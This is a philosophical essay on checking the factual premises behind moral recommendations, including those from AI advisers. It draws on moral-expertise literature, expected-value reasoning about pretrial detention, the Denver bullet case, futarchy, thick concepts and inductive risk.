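# Verifying the empirical premises of AI moral recommendations

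## Moral advice and the problem of checking an adviser

A moral recommendation is advice that someone should or should not carry out an act or policy. People have long gone to friends, clergy and ethics committees for such advice, and they now go to AI systems too. Most of it rests partly on factual claims about what will happen, how likely it is, and how the people involved will respond. Observation can settle many of these claims even when nobody knows how to settle the moral question.

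Suppose a woman asks an AI system whether to lend this month's rent to a friend who is addicted to heroin and alcohol. The system advises her to refuse until he gets treatment. It predicts that he will enter a clinic within the month if she refuses, but will put off treatment again if she lends him the money. She refuses, and a month later he has lost his flat and has not entered a clinic. This case is adapted from one by the philosopher Philip Nickel, in which the adviser is a mother. *Moral Testimony* (Fletcher, 2016) quotes and discusses Nickel's case.

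The woman now knows that a prediction failed, but she does not yet know whether she did wrong or whether to take the system's moral advice next time.

### The mixed argument

Written out, the advice looks something like this:

1. If refusing a friend money will get him into treatment, one ought to refuse it.
2. Refusing this friend the rent will get him into treatment.
3. So she ought to refuse him the rent.

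Line 1 is an evaluative premise, a claim about what matters, how much it matters, or what morality forbids or requires. Line 2 is an empirical premise, a factual claim that the recommendation depends on. In this case it is a prediction. Line 3 is the verdict. We call any argument of this form a mixed argument.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives a tidier example. John believes he ought to give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar, but he does not know which one that is. Stephanie, who works in the non-profit sector, tells him, and he donates to it. She has supplied only line 2. If her figures are wrong, John's money goes to the wrong charity, though neither of them has made a mistake about morality.

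The argument needs line 1. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that writers on morals begin with statements about what is the case, concerning God or human affairs, and then move without notice to statements about what ought to be. An "ought" expresses a new relation, and Hume could not conceive how anyone might deduce it from statements of an entirely different kind. Interpreters still disagree about how much Hume meant to rule out. Even on the most modest reading, though, the woman cannot work out what she ought to do from facts about heroin, landlords and clinics alone, however many she has. She also needs a claim about what those facts give her reason to do.

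Evidence can still bear on a moral verdict. The facts *alone* do not establish the verdict, but once line 1 is in place, the argument depends on line 2. Earlier in the same section, Hume describes how factual error misdirects conduct: a person expects pleasure from an object that will not give it, or chooses means that defeat the end. He calls someone who errs like this "more to be lamented than blam'd". That seems fair to say of the woman, but it is less comforting about an adviser, because an adviser who makes such mistakes will often give bad advice, blameworthy or not.

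*Moral Knowledge* (Phillips, 2020), a review of a book by the philosopher Sarah McGrath, uses T. M. Scanlon's distinction between pure and mixed normative claims. A pure normative claim neither makes nor presupposes any claim about natural facts, while a mixed one does. The truth of a mixed claim therefore depends on the facts, but which facts matter is itself a normative question. "She ought to refuse him the rent" is a mixed claim, and news from the clinic is relevant to it only because line 1 makes treatment relevant.

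McGrath's book describes two routes from evidence to moral belief. In the first, evidence confirms a moral claim indirectly by confirming a fact that grounds it, as in a mixed argument. For the second, suppose you believe that some behavior is seriously wrong and that a certain person is morally upstanding, and then you discover that this person does it regularly. Sometimes it is reasonable to become less sure that the behavior is wrong. Phillips finds this persuasive, but adds that the evidence works only through the auxiliary assumption that the person is upstanding. That assumption is itself moral, so the example does not cross Hume's gap on facts alone.

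This limits what the woman can learn from what happened to her friend that month. When line 2 turns out to be false, the verdict loses that support, but it may still be right for another reason, such as that she could not spare the money. And even if the friend had walked into a clinic on the tenth day, that would not have shown that one may use the threat of homelessness to pressure a friend for his own good.

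### Why a moral adviser is hard to check

A user can check an AI's prediction by waiting to see whether it comes true, but moral advice is harder to check. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, McGrath compares moral advisers with weather apps. If an app forecasts rain in the next thirty minutes, anyone can step outside and see whether it was right, without a second app or any knowledge of meteorology. Similarly, customers can tell whose shoes last even if cobblers disagree about how to make them. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, have theories that will often give different answers to moral questions, and we would have to use our own moral judgment to decide between them. We would therefore have no independent check, meaning a way to test an adviser's reliability without first judging the answers by the method under test.

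The argument comes from McGrath's 2008 paper "Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise", where it belongs to a larger case against claims to know the answers to hotly contested moral questions. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, and Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, both set it out. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Picking out the experts in a field is most straightforward where there is an independent check, itself free of serious controversy, on who is getting things right.
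2. Morality has no such check. Nor have the people who study it longest converged on answers.
3. So even if moral experts exist, we are in no position to say who they are.
4. On contested moral questions, then, we cannot settle the matter by pointing to the experts, as we can when the public disputes evolution and biologists do not.
5. So each of us has no more reason to suspect error in our opponents than in ourselves, and our contested moral beliefs fall short of knowledge.

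The move from 4 to 5 is the weak one. As Sherman points out, one can have reason to think that an opponent is mistaken without being able to identify any experts. The philosopher Nathan King raised the abolitionists as an objection to McGrath, who agreed that they had good reason to believe that financial interests in the slave trade had skewed their opponents' moral judgment. Nobody has an independent check showing that money distorts *moral* judgment in particular, so people believe it by induction from other subjects in which they can see money distorting judgment. The abolitionists thus extended a finding about reliability to a subject where one cannot check it. Testable facts also bear on the dispute over slavery more directly, since many of slavery's defenders relied on claims about race that we can now recognize as false.

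Steps 1 to 3 are stronger, though McGrath told Pierson and Gibert that the difference between morals and weather is one of degree. Unrest in a society is some evidence that the society is unjust. If you have repeatedly resisted someone's moral opinions and later come to share them, that person has earned some trust on the questions where you still disagree. Utilitarians can claim such a record, since Bentham was ahead of his time on animals and Mill on women, and McGrath grants that it counts in their favor. But anyone who assesses these examples relies on today's moral beliefs to decide who was right, so a critic who rejects those beliefs can reject the assessment. Some philosophers instead look at whether the lives of people who take the advice get better or worse.

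Michael Cholbi's credentials problem, which dates from 2007, reaches a similar place by starting from the person who needs the advice:

1. Moral experts have no need of other people's moral expertise. The people who need it are non-experts.
2. To establish that a would-be adviser is an expert, one must be able to tell whether the adviser's answers to complex moral situations are correct.
3. Non-experts do not know enough to tell.
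4. So the people who need a moral expert cannot identify one, whether or not any exist.

The problem would remain even if all the real experts agreed, as long as outsiders could not tell them from confident impostors. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, explains step 3 by describing what deference involves. A person who defers to an expert implicitly disclaims the ability to evaluate the evidence fully, and accepts the judgment largely because an expert vouches for it. This is harmless if the expert's reliability can be confirmed some other way. A traveler with a terrible sense of direction can still find a good guide, because anyone can tell when they have arrived. But someone with poor moral judgment who looks for a moral expert will tend to choose people who share that poor judgment. Similarly, when users rate an AI system's moral answers, high ratings may show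 only that the system agrees with them.

Training or learning might serve as the credential. Singer once listed five marks of a moral expert: sound reasoning, a grasp of moral concepts, knowledge of the main ethical theories, relevant factual information, and time to reflect. McGrath replies in the interview that attentive undergraduates would qualify after an introductory course, and that professors who meet every criterion still disagree with one another, so some of them must be wrong. A current language model can recite the theories and spot textbook fallacies, and it has absorbed more facts than any professor. If McGrath is right, none of that shows that its moral verdicts are reliable.

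### Pure and impure deference

Both arguments are about trusting someone's moral judgment as such, and people often trust an adviser for a humbler reason. In *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), McGrath describes pure moral deference as treating another person as having "purely moral information that one lacks". Deference is impure, in the term McGrath adopted later, when one trusts the adviser for knowing more of the non-moral facts. A student who writes down a history professor's judgment that a certain Nazi was the worst of them all defers impurely, since what the professor knows better is who did what. McGrath contrasts the student with a man who has all the facts about factory farming, still thinks that eating meat seems fine, and becomes a vegetarian because his wife says it is wrong. (People also defer when they are tired or have a stake in the quarrel. McGrath does not count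 these cases as pure either.)

The man strikes most people as odd, and philosophers disagree about why. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, treats this oddness as a problem for anyone who believes in objective moral facts: if such facts exist and some are hard to see, deferring to those who see them best should be no stranger than deferring about geography. In the abstract for an August 2026 talk, *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, McGrath (2026) holds that pure deference leaves people unable to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and defends this explanation over some of its rivals using cases involving artificial moral advisers. An objection of this kind would apply even to an adviser who was always correct. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, separates it from the epistemic objection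 that we have no moral experts or cannot tell who they are, and considers the epistemic one weaker because most of us know somebody wiser than ourselves. That may be right, but we usually know such people well and have watched them for years, and few people know an AI system that way.

Impure deference raises none of these difficulties in principle, and most advice contains a good deal of it. Nickel used the rent story to show what is wrong with deferring on moral questions, but Fletcher finds nothing wrong with the deference in it. When the mother says "you ought not to lend him the money", her child can assume that they care about roughly the same things. Her words are purely moral, but the child can therefore use them as evidence of how likely she thinks the friend is to give up the habit. Similarly, if you and I both believe that eating fish is wrong provided that fish feel pain, and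 you know far more than I do about which creatures feel pain, I can take your statement that eating fish is wrong as evidence that fish feel pain.

Fletcher's reading presumes that the adviser shares the listener's view of which facts would matter morally, and that the adviser tracks those facts. A son or daughter has decades of evidence for both. The woman with the AI system has much less, and a bare "don't lend it" would leave her guessing whether the advice rested on a prediction or a value she didn't share. She is better off with the prediction spelled out, even though it failed, because she can see where the advice went wrong.

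Moral advice in hospitals can depend heavily on facts. Clinical ethicists advise patients, families and staff on how a patient ought to be treated, and much of what they are unsure about is clinical, such as whether the patient is able to make the decision, whether an old directive still reflects the patient's wishes, or whether the patient is in pain. Cholbi remarks that an expert on the ethics of dying must know at least roughly which interventions tend to prolong life, and that ignorance of the relevant facts can disqualify a person from being a moral expert.

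The factual part of moral advice also avoids the credentials problem, because a person with no moral expertise can check whether the friend entered the clinic and count how often the same adviser has been right about such things. A poor record gives reason to doubt every verdict that relies on forecasts of that kind. It is less clear what a good record shows about the adviser's moral judgment, since a system might predict evictions, relapses and recoveries better than any social worker and still give the wrong weight to a friend's freedom to ruin his own life.

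## Splitting a recommendation into predictions and value weights

The advice about the rent was easy to split because it depended on a single prediction. Most recommendations combine several predictions with several judgments of importance, and advisers seldom put numbers on either. Separating them takes about six steps.

1. List the options, including any that nobody has argued for. The woman could lend her friend the money or refuse, but she could also pay his landlord directly.
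2. List the outcomes that matter. He may enter a clinic, lose his flat, spend the money on heroin or stop speaking to her.
3. For each option, estimate how probable each outcome is. These estimates are the empirical premises.
4. Give each outcome a weight for how good or bad it is, and strike out any option that would break a prohibition. Weights and prohibitions are evaluative premises, and so is the choice of outcomes in step 2.
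5. Combine the probabilities with the weights, and compare the options that remain.
6. Change the inputs one at a time and see which changes reverse the answer.

The last step shows which facts are worth checking. A decisive premise is an empirical premise whose falsity would change the recommendation. If the woman cannot spare the money, the prediction about the clinic is not decisive, because she should refuse either way.

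### The expected-value formula

The usual way to carry out step 5 is to calculate each option's expected value:

EV(a) = P(o₁ | a) × V(o₁) + P(o₂ | a) × V(o₂) + …

Here *a* is an option, and o₁, o₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. P(o₁ | a) is the probability of the first outcome if one takes option *a*, and V(o₁) is how good or bad that outcome would be. For each option, one multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. One then recommends the option with the highest total.

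The formula fits utilitarianism most directly, with V as the total well-being in an outcome. It also fits other views, since V can give extra weight to equality, to the worst-off, or to one's own friends. But it requires that the rightness of an option depend only on how good and how probable its outcomes are. All values must also fit on one scale, and a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 units must be exactly as bad as a certain loss of 1. People who care especially about avoiding the worst case reject this equivalence. The single scale, or at least adding values across people, is unacceptable to those who think no number of mild headaches could outweigh a death.

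Value weights represent prohibitions badly. If a ban on torture is represented by a huge but finite negative value, a large enough benefit will outweigh it. The formula will also recommend torturing one person to stop someone else from torturing two, which most believers in the ban reject. If the value is infinite, even the slightest chance that an option leads to torture outweighs every other consideration. It is therefore better to remove forbidden options first and use the formula only on the rest. Someone who thinks that rights give way in an emergency can add a level of harm above which the forbidden option is considered again.

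### Release or detain before trial

Suppose a court must decide whether to release a defendant awaiting trial. Detention does 1 unit of harm, and a serious offense on release would do 5. Assume for now that detention would prevent the offense and that release does no other harm. If the probability of an offense is *p*, release has an expected harm of 5*p* and detention has a certain harm of 1. These are equal when *p* is 0.20. This is the break-even probability, the probability of an outcome at which the recommendation switches from one option to the other. With a forecast of 0.10, release has an expected harm of 0.5, half that of detention, so the court should release the defendant.

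If the offense instead counts as 12 units of harm, the break-even probability falls to 1/12, or about 0.083, and the same forecast of 0.10 gives release an expected harm of 1.2. The court should now detain the defendant, even though the evidence about them is unchanged.

We can also hold the forecast fixed and find the weight at which the recommendation changes. If the probability of an offense is 0.10, the recommendation changes when the offense is given a weight of 10 units. A judge who gives it 5 units and a colleague who gives it 9 don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should release the defendant. Similarly, at a weight of 5 units, the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.05 or 0.15, but at 12 units it depends on which probability is right.

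The unstated assumption that detention simply prevents the offense is an empirical premise, and it may be false. Suppose the defendant would lose a job while in jail, and that this would create a 0.03 chance of a serious offense afterwards. With the offense weighted at 12 units, the expected harm of detention is now 1 + (0.03 × 12) = 1.36, against 1.2 for release, so the court should release the defendant instead of detaining them.

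All of these weights are invented. Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, tried to measure real ones. They asked survey respondents to imagine themselves both as a detainee and as a crime victim, and to say, for example, how much time in jail would be as bad as a burglary. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers varied little by race, gender, class, or personal experience of jail or crime.

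If a month in jail does 1 unit of harm, then on these figures an aggravated assault also does 1, and the break-even probability is 1. The court would have to be certain of the assault for a month's detention to break even. At a 20% risk, the state would have to jail five people for a month each, doing 5 units of harm, to prevent one assault. Actual forecasts are lower still. In the highest-risk group of one widely used risk assessment tool, only 2.5% of defendants were rearrested for a violent offense within a month. (Rearrest is an imperfect measure of offending, and nobody observes what detained people would have done if released.) To justify a month's detention at that level of risk, a court would have to count the offense as forty times as bad as the month in jail.

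American jails nevertheless hold almost 500,000 people awaiting trial on a given day, according to 2017 figures cited by Stevenson and Mayson. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts implicitly give a detainee's well-being less weight than a potential victim's. They think the law doesn't allow that discount, because it presumes defendants innocent and prohibits punishment before trial. But they admit that weighing the two equally can seem unjust when a defendant has credibly threatened a particular person. A survey can measure what most people would choose for themselves, but it can't settle the evaluative premise that courts should use the median answer as their weight and count everyone's harm equally.

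Some people will object to the whole calculation because they believe the state may never lock up a responsible adult for what she might do. Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge that many thoughtful people hold this view, although American law permits such detention. Anyone who holds it rules out detention at step 4, whether the forecast is 0.10 or 0.90. Even perfect predictions from an AI system would then be irrelevant to whether to detain, though they might still help a court choose among the remaining options, such as different kinds of supervision.

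### The factual conditions of duties and rights

Even that prohibition depends on some facts. It protects *responsible* adults, so its defenders have to know whether the defendant is one, and a psychiatrist may have evidence about that. They also have to know the court's actual reason for detaining her. If she has already broken a condition of her release, the court may be responding to that rather than to something she might do.

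Many other duties and rights are like this. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult without consent, so it matters whether the patient agreed, and to what. People ought to keep their promises, so it matters what they promised and whether the other person has since released them. Many people think it matters morally whether a doctor gave morphine to relieve pain or to hasten death, so for them the doctor's intention is a relevant fact, though hard to establish. If the woman had told her friend in the spring that she would cover his rent whenever he fell short, a believer in strict promise-keeping would want to know that before any facts about clinics.

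Most of these facts concern the past or the present. You check them by reading the consent form or asking the people who were there, and waiting to see what happens next seldom helps. So a good forecaster is not necessarily good at establishing them. An AI system that hears only one side of a quarrel may predict the consequences of breaking a promise quite well but be wrong about what was promised.

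Uncertainty about such facts is awkward for anyone who believes in absolute prohibitions. One such prohibition is that the state may never punish an innocent person. No court is completely certain of guilt, so if the prohibition covers every act with some chance of punishing the innocent, the state may not punish anyone. To avoid this, a defender of the prohibition has to say how sure a court must be. They might set that threshold by weighing wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals, which makes it a break-even probability like the one for detention. Or they might hold that it reflects what the state owes to the accused, and refuse to trade it against anything. Either way, applying the prohibition now requires judging whether the evidence about the defendant meets the threshold.

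### The Denver bullet dispute

So far a single person or court has supplied all the inputs, but public disputes involve many people, who may not know which inputs they disagree about. Two advisers might both recommend releasing a defendant, one because he puts the risk at 0.10 and the harm of an offense at 5, the other because he puts them at 0.05 and 12. If they come to agree that the risk is 0.15, only the second should switch to detention. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, call this false agreement. They also review experiments that found the opposite, in which pairs of people who had learned to weigh the same information differently gradually came to weigh it similarly, but went on disagreeing because they applied their new weights inconsistently.

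People also let the verdict they want influence their view of the facts. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, describes a 1979 experiment with 24 students who favored capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each read about two invented studies, one of which found that executions deter murder while the other did not. One study compared different states, and the other compared the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty. For half of the students the experimenters swapped the methods, so that each result came with the other design. Students thought better of whichever study supported their own side, whatever its method. (MacCoun adds that this is not always irrational, since people with good evidence for a belief may reasonably be harder on a study that contradicts it.)

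One remedy is to have one group judge the facts and another choose the weights. The best-known trial took place in Denver. In 1974 the city's police department wanted to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets, which it said too often failed to stop a person from firing back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. He argued that it flattens on impact, which makes it better at stopping people and less likely to pass through them or ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets under another name and caused far worse injuries. The proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) would have banned them. The city held the usual public hearings, and each side found ballistics experts to support it.

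The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who published their account in 1976, noticed that everyone was arguing for or against particular bullets. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, retells what they did about it. In effect, politicians were giving opinions on ballistics and ballistics experts were giving opinions on social policy. Hammond and Adelman therefore split the work:

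- They asked the policymakers what they cared about in a bullet. Three things emerged: stopping effectiveness (the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders.
- Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each of the three, without having to say which bullet the police should use.
- The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested that all three count equally.
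- They combined the ratings with the equal weights and looked for the bullet with the best total.

The experts' ratings showed that stopping effectiveness depends mostly on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and harm to bystanders depend mostly on how far the bullet penetrates. A bullet could therefore do well on all three, although both sides had talked as if a bullet that was better at stopping people must also do more damage. The highest-scoring bullet had greater stopping effectiveness than the standard bullet and was less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the hollow-point the chief had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

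This was a success, and most of it came from the facts. The new bullet beat the old one on all three dimensions, so nobody needed weights to see that it was an improvement. Dawes notes that only eight of the bullets were on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other bullet was at least as good on both stopping effectiveness and harm and better on one of them. Any sensible set of weights would have picked one of those eight. The city had been arguing over two bullets, and much of the improvement came from listing all the options.

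The weights are less satisfactory. Dhami and Mumpower report that Adelman later concluded that policymakers should be responsible for the value judgments and technical experts for the factual ones. In Denver the policymakers chose the dimensions, but the researchers set the weights and the council merely went along with them. Equal weights were not neutral either. The ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders rose and fell almost exactly together, so counting both put about two-thirds of the total weight on something close to a single property. If the policymakers had listed "harm" as one item, equal weights would have given it only half. Someone who thought that a police officer's life depended on stopping power could fairly have complained that it got too little weight.

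Dawes offers a general reason not to worry too much about exact weights: different weights often produce similar rankings. If two qualities are uncorrelated across the options, a score that counts the first quality double has a correlation of 0.80 with a score that counts the second double. The rankings are much less similar when the qualities conflict. If the qualities have a correlation of *r*, the two scores have a correlation of (4 + 5*r*)/(5 + 4*r*), which falls to zero when *r* is −0.8. Moral disputes often involve such conflicts, because once people have discarded the options that are worse in every respect, more of one good thing usually means less of another. The choice of weights can then determine the ranking.

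Dawes argues for using a formula rather than experts' overall judgments because people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining the information. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model using the recorded features did. Both methods could be checked against the patients' survival. In Denver, no outcome could show which bullet was morally correct, so the argument for the formula there is more modest. The formula applied the same rule to every bullet, and anyone who disliked the rule could see what it was.

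### Wording a factual claim so that it can fail

The Denver experts had a well-defined job, but in many disputes the factual claims are too vague for anyone to judge. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, a chapter by the sociologist Allan Mazur with Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, first published as an article in 1979, describes an attempt to fix this. Marino and Becker were scientific critics of new high-voltage power lines in upstate New York. Mazur, acting as a neutral referee, asked them and four experts on the other side to help list the facts in dispute.

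Marino and Becker first claimed that fields from the lines "can" affect the human body, that they were "likely" to, and that nobody could show any such effect to be harmless. Their opponents objected that these claims were untestable, because refuting "can" would require proving an effect impossible, and nobody had said how probable "likely" was. Marino and Becker then revised their claim to say that people who had lived with the field of a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, signs of stress, heart and nervous function, and behavior. They named measures for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. Comparing exposed and unexposed people could show this claim to be false. One opponent still wanted a complete list of measures, since otherwise Marino and Becker could always name another one. During the exchange,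 they also learned that an expert on the other side did not hold a view they had long attributed to him.

The same test applies to advice from an AI system. "He'll do better if you refuse" is compatible with almost anything that happens to the friend, whereas "he will enter a clinic within the month" could be proved wrong, and it was. A claim can pass the test without being free of all values. Mazur and his co-authors think that values all sides share can stay mixed in with the facts without causing trouble, and that only openly contested ones need to be separated out. For example, both sides in a dispute over a nuclear plant can count cancers while disagreeing about how many to accept in exchange for the electricity.

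Better wording did not end the power-line dispute. The experts who considered the lines safe refused to debate the list in public, and one said a debate might give Marino's arguments credibility they did not deserve.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson would deal with reluctant or biased experts by paying people for accurate predictions. His manifesto *Futarchy* proposes a form of government in which citizens would still decide democratically what they want. Their elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement after the fact. Betting markets would estimate how proposed policies would affect that measure, and a policy would become law whenever the markets clearly estimated that it would raise expected welfare.

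Suppose the legislature has defined a welfare score from 0 to 100 and is considering a carbon tax. Speculators trade an asset that will pay one dollar in ten years for each point of the score at that time. They trade it in two markets. The organizers cancel all trades and return the money in the first market if the tax fails to pass, and in the second if it passes. The price in each market is thus a conditional forecast of welfare, with the tax in the first market and without it in the second. If the asset trades at $62 in the first market and $60 in the second, speculators expect welfare to be two points higher with the tax than without it, and the tax becomes law.

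This is the same split as in Denver, with different people in the two roles. The legislature supplies the outcomes and their weights, and speculators supply the probabilities. Speculators who know little lose money until they leave. The legislature also has to choose its weights before the markets have priced most of the policies that will come up, which makes it harder to adjust the weights to favor a particular policy. Hanson points out that racetrack odds have beaten racetrack experts, that orange juice futures have improved on government weather forecasts, and that betting markets have beaten polls at predicting American elections. These results are encouraging, but they concern events that happen soon and often, and a nation's welfare a decade after a tax is much harder to price.

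The main objection is that whoever defines the measure decides what every law will aim at. If the measure leaves out loneliness, or the treatment of a small minority, speculators have no financial reason to consider it, and a policy that makes it worse can pass easily.

Hanson replies that voters would have as much control over values as they have now. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy aggregates both values and information, and that he wants to change how it handles information and "leave the value part alone". He also thinks an adequate measure is within reach, because travelers have little trouble telling rich, satisfied nations from poor, miserable ones, and gross domestic product (GDP) roughly tracks the difference. GDP might be good enough, and representatives could add happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on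 beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013), the academic version of the proposal, argues in its abstract that people who already recommend policies because regressions suggest those policies will raise GDP should be willing to accept similar advice from a market.

That is a fair answer to the claim that welfare cannot be measured at all, but it is less convincing about particular laws. A measure can rank Denmark above a country in civil war and still be wrong about whether a law raises or lowers welfare. If the law changes welfare by only half a point, a small omission from the measure can be as large as the law's effect. The appeal to elected representatives also assumes that they can agree on weights, but the policymakers in Denver could not agree on how to weight three properties of a bullet.

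Futarchy also handles prohibitions poorly. A right can enter the welfare measure only as a weighted item, and speculators may expect other gains to outweigh it. If they thought that jailing people for offenses they had not yet committed would raise measured welfare, the policy would pass. People who think such detention is wrong whatever its effects would need a constitution or a court to rule it out before betting began.

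## Where facts and values do not separate cleanly

The ballistics experts in Denver could rate the bullets because someone had already defined "stopping effectiveness" for them. Without that definition, they would have been arguing about what the police needed. Nobody has done this work for most advice, and sometimes it is doubtful whether anyone could do it without first taking a side on the moral question. Value judgments can enter through the wording of a premise, the decision that the evidence is good enough, or the choice of which outcomes to forecast and how to measure them.

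### Thick concepts

Suppose the AI system had also told the woman that refusing her friend the rent would not be cruel. A month later he is sleeping in his car, and he tells her it was cruel. They could agree about every date and dollar amount and still disagree about whether her refusal was cruel.

"Cruel", "kind", "tactful" and "selfish" are thick concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016), applying a thick concept "somehow involves both evaluation and a substantial amount of non-evaluative description". "Wrong" is a thin concept, and someone who calls an act wrong condemns it without saying much about what it was like.

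The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that one could always split a word like "cruel" into a description that anyone can check and a condemnation that one may accept or refuse. The description might be "knowingly causes severe suffering", but that also fits a dentist who has run out of anesthetic and is not cruel. "Causes needless suffering" excludes the dentist, but the woman and her friend disagree about whether the suffering was needless. Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy*, argues that the split fails for this reason, since nobody can say what the descriptive meaning of "cruel" is without using the word or a synonym. Bernard Williams, who coined the term "thick concept", took seriously a related argument about how people apply such words to new cases. They are guided by the concern that gives the word its point, so an observer who did not share that concern might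 study many cruel acts and still fail to recognize the next one.

Scientists often deal with this by stipulating a definition. Dupré, in *Fact and Value*, imagines a psychologist who counts a child as violent if he commits more than five acts of aggression an hour. "Sam is a violent little boy" is then a plain report, and the psychologist could make it plainer still by saying that Sam scored 84 on a scale of physical assertiveness. But Sam's parents and teachers want to know whether 84 is bad and whether they should do something about it. Anyone who has to act on the score needs an evaluative word again. Dupré's harder example is rape. Not long ago the concept did not apply to a husband who forced sex on his wife, because people assumed that she had no right to refuse him. Once that changed, anyone forecasting the number of rapes in a city would have needed a higher figure, even if nobody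 had behaved differently.

Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, replies that arguments of this kind generally assume too much about what their opponents are committed to. At least for checking advice, those opponents don't need to supply a synonym for "cruel" or describe everything the word covers. They only need to describe what will happen to this friend. Whether he will have lost the flat by the end of the month and whether he will stop answering her calls are questions with clear answers, and people who disagree about whether the refusal was cruel can accept the same answers. One could even ask the system to predict whether seven out of ten mutual friends, on hearing the story, would call the refusal cruel. A correct prediction would show that the system knows how those ten people use the word.

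I would therefore keep thick words out of any forecast that someone plans to score. If a forecast contains "cruel", its score depends partly on the grader's moral views, so the test is no longer an independent check.

### Inductive risk

A system can avoid every thick word and still have to decide when to assert something. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that this decision always involves values:

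1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

We demand far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wanted to know what probability the Manhattan Project scientists demanded for the hypothesis that their first bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever thought about the question in those terms.

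The standard of evidence works like the break-even probability for pretrial detention. If wrongly accepting a hypothesis does harm *A*, wrongly rejecting it does harm *R*, and the hypothesis has probability *p* of being true, then accepting it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *A* and rejecting it has an expected harm of *p* × *R*. Accepting is better once *p* is above *A*/(*A* + *R*). If passing a lethal drug is 999 times as bad as scrapping a safe one, the threshold is 0.999. If shipping bad buckles is three times as bad as scrapping good ones, it is 0.75. How serious each mistake is depends on values. The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

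Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepts most of this argument but uses it to reject the first step. Suppose a laboratory has tested a sample from a lot of polio vaccine and must say whether the lot is free of live virus. A physician wants to use the vaccine on a child, and a veterinarian wants to use it on a pet monkey. A 98% probability that the lot is clean may be enough for the monkey but not for the child. Whether the laboratory declares the lot clean or not, its verdict will be wrong for one of them, and always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. The laboratory should therefore report the 98% probability to both and let each decide.

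Jeffrey admitted that reporting probabilities looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a probability. It suits AI systems much better, since they can attach a probability to any prediction and give the same one to everyone who asks. A system that says only "the vaccine is safe" has applied someone's threshold for how probable a claim must be before it is stated as fact, and the user cannot tell whose threshold it is.

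Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, makes the same point about error estimates. They can also be wrong, so someone has to decide whether they are reliable enough, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

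The objection seems to me weaker against a forecaster with a long record. If a system has said "98%" about a thousand lots and roughly 980 were clean, nobody needs to ask what it accepted to reach that figure. A one-off claim has no such record, so the objection is as strong as before. Communicating the results also poses a practical problem. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the critics that the original argument was faulty, but defends its conclusion for people who advise governments, partly because of how they have to communicate their results. An AI system that turns a probability of 0.12 into "unlikely" has the same problem, because someone has to choose which probabilities count as "unlikely".

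### The same rat livers, read three times

Reporting probabilities does not help if values have already affected the data. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, shows how this can happen with a study of dioxin that Dow Chemical toxicologists published in 1978 and that regulators relied on heavily. The toxicologists gave female rats one of three daily doses for two years, kept others as controls, and then examined slides of their livers for tumors. In 1980 a pathologist re-read the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 1990 a panel of seven did so again, at the request of the paper industry. The counts of rats with tumors, as Douglas gives them, were:

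| Daily dose of dioxin | 1978 reading | 1980 reading | 1990 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 nanogram per kg | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 nanograms per kg | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 nanograms per kg | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

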